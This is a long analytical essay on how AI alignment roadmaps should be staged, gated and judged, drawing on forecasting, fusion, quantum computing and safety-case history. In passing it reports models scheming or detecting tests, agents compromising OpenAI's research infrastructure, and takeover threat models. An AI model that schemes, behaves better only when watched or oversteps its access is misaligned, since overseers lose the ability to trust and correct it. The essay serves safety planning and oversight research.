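Unexpected results in fusion mostly pushed the goal further away. AI forecasters have been surprised in both directions, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has documented its own surprises unusually well. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI companies automating their research during 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

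The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November.

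All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

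METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A better measurement could therefore push the dates back again. But a group that follows the subject full time has revised its dates by years twice within twelve months, in opposite directions, so anyone planning safety work has to allow for a wide range of capability dates, including very early ones.

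A larger group of forecasters did better on average, but not on the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted AI's progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of difficult mathematics and on a set of machine learning problems. They predicted a top score of 88 percent on a coding test, where the best model scored 81, and 62 percent on a hacking test, where the best model scored 82. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to High, and OpenAI did raise it.

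Mathematics sped up even more abruptly in 2026. A LessWrong post by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four, so nobody extrapolating from earlier years would have planned for this. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was among the problems AI resolved that autumn.

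Solar power also grew faster than official projections, and almost everyone benefited. But when AI capabilities arrive early, people have less time to develop safeguards.

### No agreed final test

A fusion plant succeeds when it sends out more electricity than it takes in. A quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048 produces two prime numbers, and anyone can multiply them to check. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test, because they need to show that a system won't do something harmful in situations nobody has tried.

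Self-driving car companies have a milder version of this problem. They need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that their cars kill no more people than human drivers do, but everyone agrees on what to count, and the cars don't detect that they are being tested and drive more carefully. AI models increasingly detect when researchers are testing them, and could behave better as a result.

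Results also go out of date quickly. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, used to focus on testing current models for *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that these tests are now its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now mainly studies how longer tasks and greater awareness of being tested affect a model's behaviour.

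Even a perfect test of the finished model would miss some of the risk. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings, so a final test would have to cover the company as well as the model.

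Planning backward from the goal is hard without an agreed test. The fusion planners of 1976 could list 21 things a demonstration reactor needed because they knew what the reactor had to do. Alignment researchers can't yet write such a list with the same confidence, so they will also find it harder to recognise a hollow milestone when they reach one.

### Plans that end in a handoff

Many alignment plans include a *handoff*, the stage at which AI systems take over most alignment research from people. The fusion and molecular manufacturing plans had nothing similar. Chip making is a partial precedent. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, but they made the important decisions themselves.

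The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes an alignment roadmap under the heading "Speculative Analysis". Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who developed its ideas, describe it as a very rough draft. They assume a worse situation than the main scenario does: a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and has to manage with limited resources. Their plan has four phases:

- The company prepares until AI makes research labour about three times as fast.
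- It then assumes that its models may be scheming, uses safeguards that would work even if they were, and gets as much safety research out of them as it can.
- At a set level of ability, it stops making its models more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
- It hands over. The AI systems then do virtually all of the work of building their successors, and make the strategic decisions too.

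The pause begins at the lowest level of general ability at which a handoff would work *if* the models were also aligned. Models at that level could at least automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen would not pause earlier, because weaker models would help less with the safety research. They usually would not pause later either, because stronger models are harder to control and people would still have to understand the models' work before relying on it.

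This threshold is a fairly clear criterion for starting the pause, the plan's most important stage, but the criterion for ending it safely is vague. To decide when to end it, Greenblatt and Larsen want tests of whether the models follow instructions, accept correction and do good research on questions whose answers are hard to check. One idea is to leave certain discoveries out of a model's training data and see whether it can rediscover them. Nobody has a full set of such tests.

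Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. They expect real companies to do worse, by racing past the thresholds and letting people gradually lose track of what the AI is doing. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong commitment from institutions and 75 percent with almost none. These are one researcher's estimates, but the range suggests that how much time and support a company gets could matter more than the technical details of its plan.

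Several leading figures reject handoff altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike has disavowed it, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Barak's approach would also need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan": the companies will keep improving their current methods and hope this is enough. In that case a handoff could still happen without anyone choosing it, as Greenblatt and Larsen fear.

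### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has given dates for the capabilities that a handoff would need. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports two predictions that Altman made in October 2025: by September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a more capable AI researcher.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

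So OpenAI met the goal on time, by its own grading. The definition sets no minimum success rate for the intern and no limit on how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with being an intern, since human interns need help too. But deciding what to research still made up a tiny share of the agents' work, and the 2028 goal will presumably require much more of it.

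OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment programme aimed to build an automated *alignment* researcher. The new goals are for automated AI research in general, and OpenAI argues that a system capable of this could also work on alignment and safety. In the September announcement, the company set dates for the two capability goals but not for the alignment work. It warned that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

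### Faster research, slower checking

The slippage of earlier roadmaps may be too gloomy a guide if AI can do research, because people had to do nearly all of that earlier work themselves. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power than before. One team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. Help from AI could greatly benefit a small number of alignment researchers, and a stage that would have taken them five years might take one.

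But AI also speeds up capability research, which safety research has to keep up with. In the two-clock example, halving both medians, from four years to two for safety and from five to 2.5 for capabilities, leaves the chance that safety comes first at 62 percent. It also cuts safety's lead from one year to six months, which leaves less time to notice a mistake. AI labour improves the odds only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

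There is some reason to expect the opposite. Capability researchers can often tell from a test score whether an idea has worked, while safety researchers may need a long time to decide whether a reassuring result is real. Suppose the four years for safety research consist of three years producing results and one year checking them, and the five years for capability research consist of 4.5 years producing results and half a year checking them. If AI makes production ten times faster but doesn't speed up checking, safety research takes 1.3 years and capability research takes 0.95. Safety research is then about three times faster than before, but its chance of finishing first falls from 62 percent to 33 percent.

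These figures are invented, but scientists do report that work is piling up at the later stages. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks in its own research.

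AI systems could do the checking too, but they are not yet very good at it. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and no model fully met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and rated their own output above better work by people. The last of these problems is especially worrying in a system that checks other AI systems' research.

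The mathematical results show how fast AI can progress when its work is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so it matters little how the proof was found or whether anyone trusts the system that found it. Some alignment work is also fairly easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a monitor catches a model they have told to cheat. Conceptual questions are harder, such as whether a result from a deliberately misaligned test model applies to one that became misaligned by itself. Greenblatt and Larsen also worry most about this kind of research, so a handoff plan probably relies on AI most heavily for the work people are least able to judge.

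### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He thinks there is still work to do on catastrophic risks, "but we're on track". He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have also argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, according to the contents page of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

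If they are right, the two-clock example should replace the capability date with the date when people put AI in charge of important things, which could be many years after a laboratory builds it. The history of self-driving cars supports their view. Waymo's cars could drive without anyone inside by 2020, but six years later the company operated in only 14 American cities.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but it rejects treating AI as just another tool, and particularly the idea that controlling it needs no technical breakthroughs. Some AI is also spreading quickly. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, almost twice what the surveyed forecasters had expected.

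Slow adoption also doesn't protect against accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026 without any customer having to adopt them. If the main danger is a model that misbehaves while helping to build its successor, the date the company starts relying on that model matters far more than the date hospitals or banks do. Narayanan's view is therefore more reassuring about AI's effects on society than about the period most alignment plans are meant to cover.

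### Boilers, rockets and proofs

Another objection is that alignment is a kind of safety engineering and doesn't resemble developing a new kind of reactor at all. In safety engineering, people find faults, fix them and add layers of protection until the system is safe enough. Airliners became safe this way, without a 30-year roadmap or a single test that proved they were safe.

The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* develops this idea from a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial to impossible by way of the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The essay puts rough numbers on three of these, and on alignment so far:

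| Problem | Estimated effort, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay's guess is that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. If the effort so far is 10,000 person-years, the whole job would need 50,000 to 100,000, more than steam engines and far less than Apollo. These figures are very loose, because AI models produced most of the underlying estimates and disagreed by a factor of seven on alignment. The essay also predicts that the work will probably not be finished in time, and calls for the field to grow more than twice as fast. Thinking of alignment as ordinary engineering therefore doesn't remove the deadline.

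Developers already have working methods for training models to be helpful and mostly honest, and that changes the reference class for alignment. The earlier roadmaps that began with a working process were on time or early. The training methods have also continued to work on more capable models, and anyone who expects this to continue can reasonably compare alignment to chip making, where engineers kept improving a known process. Fusion and P versus NP are better comparisons for those who think the methods will fail once models are much smarter than their overseers, because on those problems money and effort may not help until somebody has a new idea.

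The comparison with boilers also depends on being able to learn from failures. Boilers exploded one at a time, and after each explosion engineers could inspect the wreckage and change the design. The AI incidents of 2026 were similar, since OpenAI found out about them and tightened its rules. But in October, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse.

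## How should a staged alignment plan be written and judged?

Some faults of the earlier roadmaps came from how they were written, and an alignment team can avoid those with little effort. The table lists seven changes, the failure each addresses, and the support for each.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Start stages on conditions, and keep dates for reviews | The 1976 fusion dates assumed budgets that never came | Mostly argument |
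| Give each stage a probability | Nobody could score "ambitious but attainable" | Evidence from forecasting, little from research planning |
| Name the result that would end the work | MIRI had no preset test for giving up its main project | Experiments on investment decisions |
| Stop by default if a safeguard is late | OpenAI worked out safeguards for Astra after the model might have needed them | Argument, and a few short pauses |
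| Keep alternative routes | The quantum panel built a goal around a code the field mostly dropped | Historical cases |
| Make each stage useful by itself | MIRI's private project left outsiders very little when it ended | Mixed |
| Record revisions publicly | Project managers hid overruns by moving the baseline | Evidence from medical trials |

### Conditions and review dates

A milestone defined by a condition ties a safeguard to what makes it necessary. For example, the rule "The monitor must pass this test before a model runs experiments unsupervised" makes sense whether models reach that point in 2027 or 2032. A fixed date would probably be wrong, since even specialist forecasters have shifted their predicted dates for AI capabilities by years within a few months.

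A plan without dates has a different weakness, because nobody can be late on it. Teams should also set review dates, perhaps every six months, when they publish their results and say how close the triggering capability seems.

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to staged plans altogether. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps leading to a great discovery rarely resemble it, so people who keep only what looks like progress will discard the steps they need. Part of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, which nobody trying to breed a car would have picked.

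They also evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while ignoring the exit and selecting robots that did something new solved it in 39. But the maze was small, and they had designed it to mislead robots that headed straight for the exit. When they opened part of the outer wall, so that robots could wander off, both methods nearly always failed.

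Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest steps, where people can already see how to proceed. That fits a plan that details the next stage and sets only conditions for the later ones. For example, a company can decide not to use a certain kind of model until somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough in alignment, even though nobody can schedule that breakthrough.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

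People who have already put money or years into a project find it hard to judge whether to continue. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students act as managers who had invested in a product that was doing badly. Students who had first set a minimum target, below which they would change course, put less additional money into it. Medical researchers go further and have an independent committee look at a trial's results partway through. The committee can recommend stopping if the treatment is harmful or has almost no chance of working.

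The stopping result has to be one the team could get, such as "we will stop if our tool does no better than a linear probe in two successive tests." A condition like "we will stop if interpretability proves impossible" would never end the project.

A strict stopping rule can also end good work. Applied in September 2012, it would have ended work on laser ignition, which succeeded ten years later. So it is better for a stopping result to end a team's automatic claim on money and staff, and for the team to then have to make a new case for them. Alignment funders should be less patient than weapons laboratories, though, because a result that arrives ten years late may be useless.

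### If a safeguard is late

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to track the danger, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold development back when necessary. Research agendas mostly plan safety progress, but a gate also requires someone who can tell that the safeguard is missing and has the power to hold the model back.

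The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when METR put Anthropic's research speed just below the threshold. If development continues by default, critics have to prove that the company has crossed the threshold. It makes sense for an alignment plan to stop development by default instead, because the company has most of the evidence and would then have to show that it hasn't crossed the threshold or that its safeguards are ready.

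The company could stop without closing the laboratory. It could keep serving its older models and use the new one for safety research, as long as it did not take the next step in capability.

Competition is the obvious threat to such a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its published commitment to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a promise to stop later is hard to believe anyway, and that a company shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice now.

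The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies will accept stops of a few weeks even while competing, but there is no comparable evidence for stops of a year. Planners can make a stopping rule more likely to hold by starting with short stops, making longer ones conditional on rivals doing the same, or getting governments to impose them on everyone, which is the only option that would bind a company that had changed its mind.

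### Routes, by-products and revisions

If three methods each have a 30 percent chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). If all three depend on the same assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons, that chance could be as low as 30 percent. Alternative routes are worth most when they would fail for different reasons. They also cost money, and the American quantum panel accepted a slower timetable to keep alternatives available.

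A stage that is useful on its own justifies some of the investment even if the plan stops there. But in molecular manufacturing, the early products were so useful that the people making them had no reason to continue. The developers of an alignment tool that sells well as a debugging aid could lose their reason to continue too. A funder who wants the later stages has to pay for them separately.

Medical researchers have the best evidence for recording plans and revisions in public. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American heart trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, but a drop that large suggests researchers had often picked their main outcome after seeing the data.

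Registration works only if someone compares the registered plan with the results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported every outcome as planned. Anthropic's archive of old goals makes it possible to compare those goals with the results, but someone outside the company has to do it.

### A fictional agenda, rewritten

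Imagine an interpretability team that publishes this agenda:

1. Identify the concepts in a mid-sized model by the end of 2027.
2. Trace how those concepts produce its behaviour by the end of 2028.
3. Explain a frontier model by the end of 2029.
4. Certify that frontier models are not deceptive by the end of 2030.

The team could claim success at the first three stages on almost any evidence, because it hasn't defined "identify", "trace" or "explain". Nothing happens if a stage is late, and frontier models may be dangerous well before 2030. Here is a better version, with invented numbers:

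| Stage | Passes if | Chance, if earlier stages passed | Team stops or rethinks if | Value of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small models | An outside group prepares 40 models, 20 of them with a hidden goal; the tool finds at least 16 of the 20, with at most two false alarms | 70% | It does no better than a linear probe in two tests | A public test for rival tools |
| 2. Models that resist | The tool passes the same test on near-frontier models trained to hide the goal from it | 50% | It finds fewer than half in two tests | Better audits of current models |
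| 3. Real problems | In six months of ordinary training runs, it finds five confirmed problems that other monitors missed | 40% | It finds none in a year | An extra working monitor |
| 4. Use as a gate | An outside panel accepts its results as evidence for letting a model do research unsupervised | 50% | It misses a serious problem and nobody can explain why | A record of what the tool cannot detect |

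The developer agrees not to let any model do research unsupervised until stage 4 has passed. If a model is ready to do so before then, people keep reviewing its work. The team runs the same tests on linear probes and on tools that translate a model's activity into text, and switches to one of them if it does better. Every January and July, the team publishes its results and any changes to the plan, showing the old wording beside the new.

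Multiplying the chances for each stage (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) gives the planned route a 7 percent chance of getting through all four. The chance of completing the first two is 35 percent, and of completing the first three, 14 percent. The first version did not show these odds. A funder might still back the agenda for its early results, but the developer would be reckless to rely on stage 4 arriving in time.

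The new tests have limits too. Finding 16 of 20 hidden goals is compatible with a true detection rate from about 56 to 94 percent. The tool would have to find about 300 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, by the rule used for deaths in self-driving cars. If the tool finds nothing in Stage 3, the result is ambiguous, because the tool may have missed problems or the models may have none. The outside group could help distinguish these cases by secretly planting a few problems in the ordinary runs.

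### Forecasting from similar projects

Reviewers can check a team's dates with *reference-class forecasting*, which Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's work on planning. If the team expects its first stage to take two years, reviewers would compare that estimate with how long similar stages took in past projects.

1. Choose a class of similar projects before looking at their outcomes, and include the abandoned ones. Here it might be ten earlier stages from machine learning research.
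2. Divide the time each took by the time planned. Say the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, and the tenth stage never finished.
3. Apply the ratios to the new plan. Only two of the ten finished within the planned time, so the chance of finishing in two years is about 20 percent. The middle of the list is 1.5, which makes three years an even bet. Eight finished within 2.3 times the plan, so an 80 percent chance requires 4.6 years.
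4. Adjust for differences that the team can document, such as a prototype that already passes part of the test.

Leaving out the unfinished stage would have made the plan look safer, because all nine of the others finished within six years. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method predicted cost and time better than standard project forecasts on a set of completed projects. But the method doesn't guarantee a good result, as the British railway HS2 showed.

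Choosing the reference class is the hard part for alignment. Comparing the team to chip makers gives an early date, while comparing it to fusion researchers gives a very late one. Publishing forecasts from two or three classes and showing how far apart they are is more honest than relying on one. Earlier alignment agendas would be the ideal class, but hardly any of them stated how long each stage was planned to take. Teams that publish planned stage lengths now will give later forecasters data to use.

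### Scoring the probabilities

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close stated probabilities came to what happened. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the team reached the milestone and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

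Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose three teams each set five milestones, reach the first three and miss the other two:

| Team | Stated chances | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for each | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for each | 0.24 |
| C | 90%, 80%, 70%, 30%, 20% | 0.05 |

Team A was overconfident and did worse than chance. Team B was right on average but couldn't tell its easy milestones from its hard ones. Team C could, so its funders would have known which two stages needed a backup.

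The score also rewards honesty. A team that believes it has a 70 percent chance of success can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so, and a worse score of 0.25 if it says 90 percent. Teams still have reason to exaggerate if funders look only at the stated probabilities, so funders have to take past scores into account.

A team can score very well by choosing milestones it is almost certain to meet, so reviewers should ask outside forecasters for probabilities too and compare the two sets of scores. They should also be slow to judge a team on five milestones, because luck can strongly affect so few results. If the milestones are independent, a team that correctly gives each one a 90 percent chance will still miss two or more of the five about 8 percent of the time.

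There is some evidence that people can learn to do this better. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in a forecasting tournament. Most of the questions were about political events within the next year, so it is unclear how much the training would help people predict research several years ahead. Anthropic already gives its goals labels such as "moderate confidence", and could start scoring them by attaching a number to each label.

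### Paying for results

The US Department of Energy runs a fusion programme in which companies negotiate milestones with the department and bear part of the cost. According to ANS's *Fusion fired up?*, they receive federal money only after completing a milestone and passing verification. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a review panel has to approve each milestone, and that the department modelled the programme on NASA's scheme for private cargo flights to the space station.

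NASA's scheme is good evidence that the method can work. In 2007 NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler, which had failed to raise enough private money. NASA had paid the company about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and it used most of the rest to replace it with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX and Orbital both reached the station, each nearly three years late. Payment on results did not keep them on schedule, but it limited NASA's loss on Rocketplane Kistler.

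The fusion programme has moved more slowly. The department chose eight companies in May 2023, but Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reports that "protracted negotiations" over the milestones lasted until June 2024. *Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* gives the budget for the first 18 months as $46 million, which is less than half a percent of what private investors had put into fusion by 2025. The five-year plan ends with preliminary engineering designs for a pilot plant, so companies can complete it without building a working reactor.

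By January 2025 several companies had completed early scientific and technical milestones, according to the Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025). Commonwealth Fusion Systems has since reached five: three concerning its SPARC machine, then a preliminary design and a technology roadmap for its planned power plant, according to its *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. In May 2026 the department approved a design report for a plant that would produce about 50 megawatts per module (Zap Energy's *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Fusion Pilot Plant Preconceptual Design Milestone* (2026)).

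Xcimer, a laser fusion company, also passed a milestone in this programme that consisted of a design and a roadmap. Four months later it agreed terms for up to $30.5 million more, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). Reviewers can learn a lot from a detailed design, but the expensive surprises at TFTR and the National Ignition Facility came from real plasmas.

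An alignment funder could pay in the same way for the first two stages of the rewritten interpretability agenda. An outside group would prepare the models with hidden goals, and the funder would pay the team when its tool found enough of those goals. But fusion companies can wait for payment because they have investors, while a small nonprofit would need part of the money in advance. A funder who expects dangerous capabilities in 2027 also can't spend 13 months negotiating, so it would have to publish standard tests and prices that any team could accept.

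Paying only for verified results may also push researchers towards safe or hollow goals, as the yearly demonstrations did in DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle project. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared biologists on long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes group produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations, but also more flops.

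This is strong evidence against paying for all research by milestone. A funder could reserve milestone payments for tools with a clear test, and fund people working on basic concepts for several years without requiring results on a schedule. Deciding how to split the money would take judgement, since neither the NASA companies nor the biologists faced a deadline like the one in alignment.

### Testing the whole plan from outside

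DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative examines a company's entire route to a useful quantum computer. The test is whether any approach can produce a machine worth more than it costs by 2033. As DARPA describes it, the initiative has three stages:

- In Stage A, a company describes a complete machine with a plausible path to building it, for up to $1 million.
- In Stage B, it produces a research plan, lists the risks and says which prototypes would reduce them, for up to $15 million.
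- In Stage C, government experts check whether the company could build the machine as designed and whether it would work, for up to $300 million.

DARPA spends little on an idea until it has survived some scrutiny. It says its quantum benchmarking initiative isn't a competition, so every company could pass or none could. Stage A took six months and involved 16 companies, alongside two from an earlier pilot (Rock-Torcivia, *DARPA’s quantum benchmarking push*, 2026). Eleven companies moved on to Stage B in November 2025 (The Quantum Insider, *DARPA Advances Quantum Computing Initiative*, 2025). In spring 2026, DARPA reopened Stage A to companies with new approaches, which keeps alternative routes available.

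On 8 October 2026, two companies were in Stage A, seven in Stage B and six in Stage C. The Stage C companies included IBM, PsiQuantum and Microsoft, despite the dispute over Microsoft's device. DARPA's experts may have seen persuasive evidence that isn't public. But reaching Stage C means only that the final checks have begun, and Microsoft and PsiQuantum got there through the pilot. Google was still in Stage A because it had joined later than the others, so the stages don't rank the companies.

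Outsiders learn little more than this, because DARPA promises to share its findings with other parts of the government, not with the public. DARPA also removes a company from the list when the company finishes a stage and restores it only after a new contract, so a missing name could mean that the company failed or that it is waiting for its next contract. DARPA thinks it "more likely than not" that at least one company will succeed by 2033, but this forecast would be hard to score because the phrase covers both 51 percent and 95 percent. If every company fails, the first would get a Brier score of 0.26 and the second would get 0.90.

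For alignment, an independent team would first ask each AI company to explain fully how it expects to make a system safe when that system is better at research than the company's staff. Many companies might fail this stage if Mowshowitz is right that they have no real plan. In the second stage, the company would list the assumptions most likely to be false and propose an experiment to test each one. In the third, the team would try to break the safeguards on real models.

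This could work well for the first two stages, because experts can find a missing step in an argument without knowing how to fill it. The third stage is harder than DARPA's, because alignment has no agreed final test. The reviewers would also need to publish their verdicts, even if they kept the technical details private. Otherwise a company could advertise that it was taking part without anyone learning what the reviewers thought.

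### Safety cases as gates

A safety case gives reviewers something specific to accept or reject. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that it covers a system's use in one setting. The main claim might be that a company can let a certain model do research without causing a catastrophe. That claim rests on supporting claims, such as that the model could not escape its computing environment, and those rest on evidence.

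*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases in decisions about development as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went part of the way, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level.

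Safety cases suit a staged plan because each claim can have an expiry condition. If a safety case relies on a model's limited abilities, the company could specify the level of ability at which that argument no longer holds. It would then need a different argument before its models reached that level.

Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But in 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had already completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. The document missed a serious fire hazard that a careful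 analysis should have found.

Westover expects something similar in AI. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover adds that requiring approval before deployment does not protect against theft of a model or its recipe, and could make companies reluctant to run tests that might reveal a danger.

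These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but weaker reasons to do without them, because a written argument at least lets outsiders identify the claim they doubt, as METR did with Anthropic's reports. If nobody can make a convincing case for a model, a plan that stops by default would hold the model back. Westover's real worry is that reviewers would approve the model anyway, so it matters a great deal who appoints them and whether they can publish a refusal.

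### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies would observe a waiting period before using a new model to help build better ones. Finally, the authorities could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.

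The evaluators could see evidence that companies now redact, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of current lab safety plans. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. Remaining liable would give companies a reason to keep looking for faults after the evaluators had passed a model.

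The wait is the easiest gate to check. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An inspector with access to the company's computing records could see when training ended and what the model did afterwards, without having to decide whether the model was safe. The inspector would still need some judgement, because a company could describe a new model as only slightly better, or describe research that improves capabilities as safety work.

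Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The statistician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, and 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

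Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
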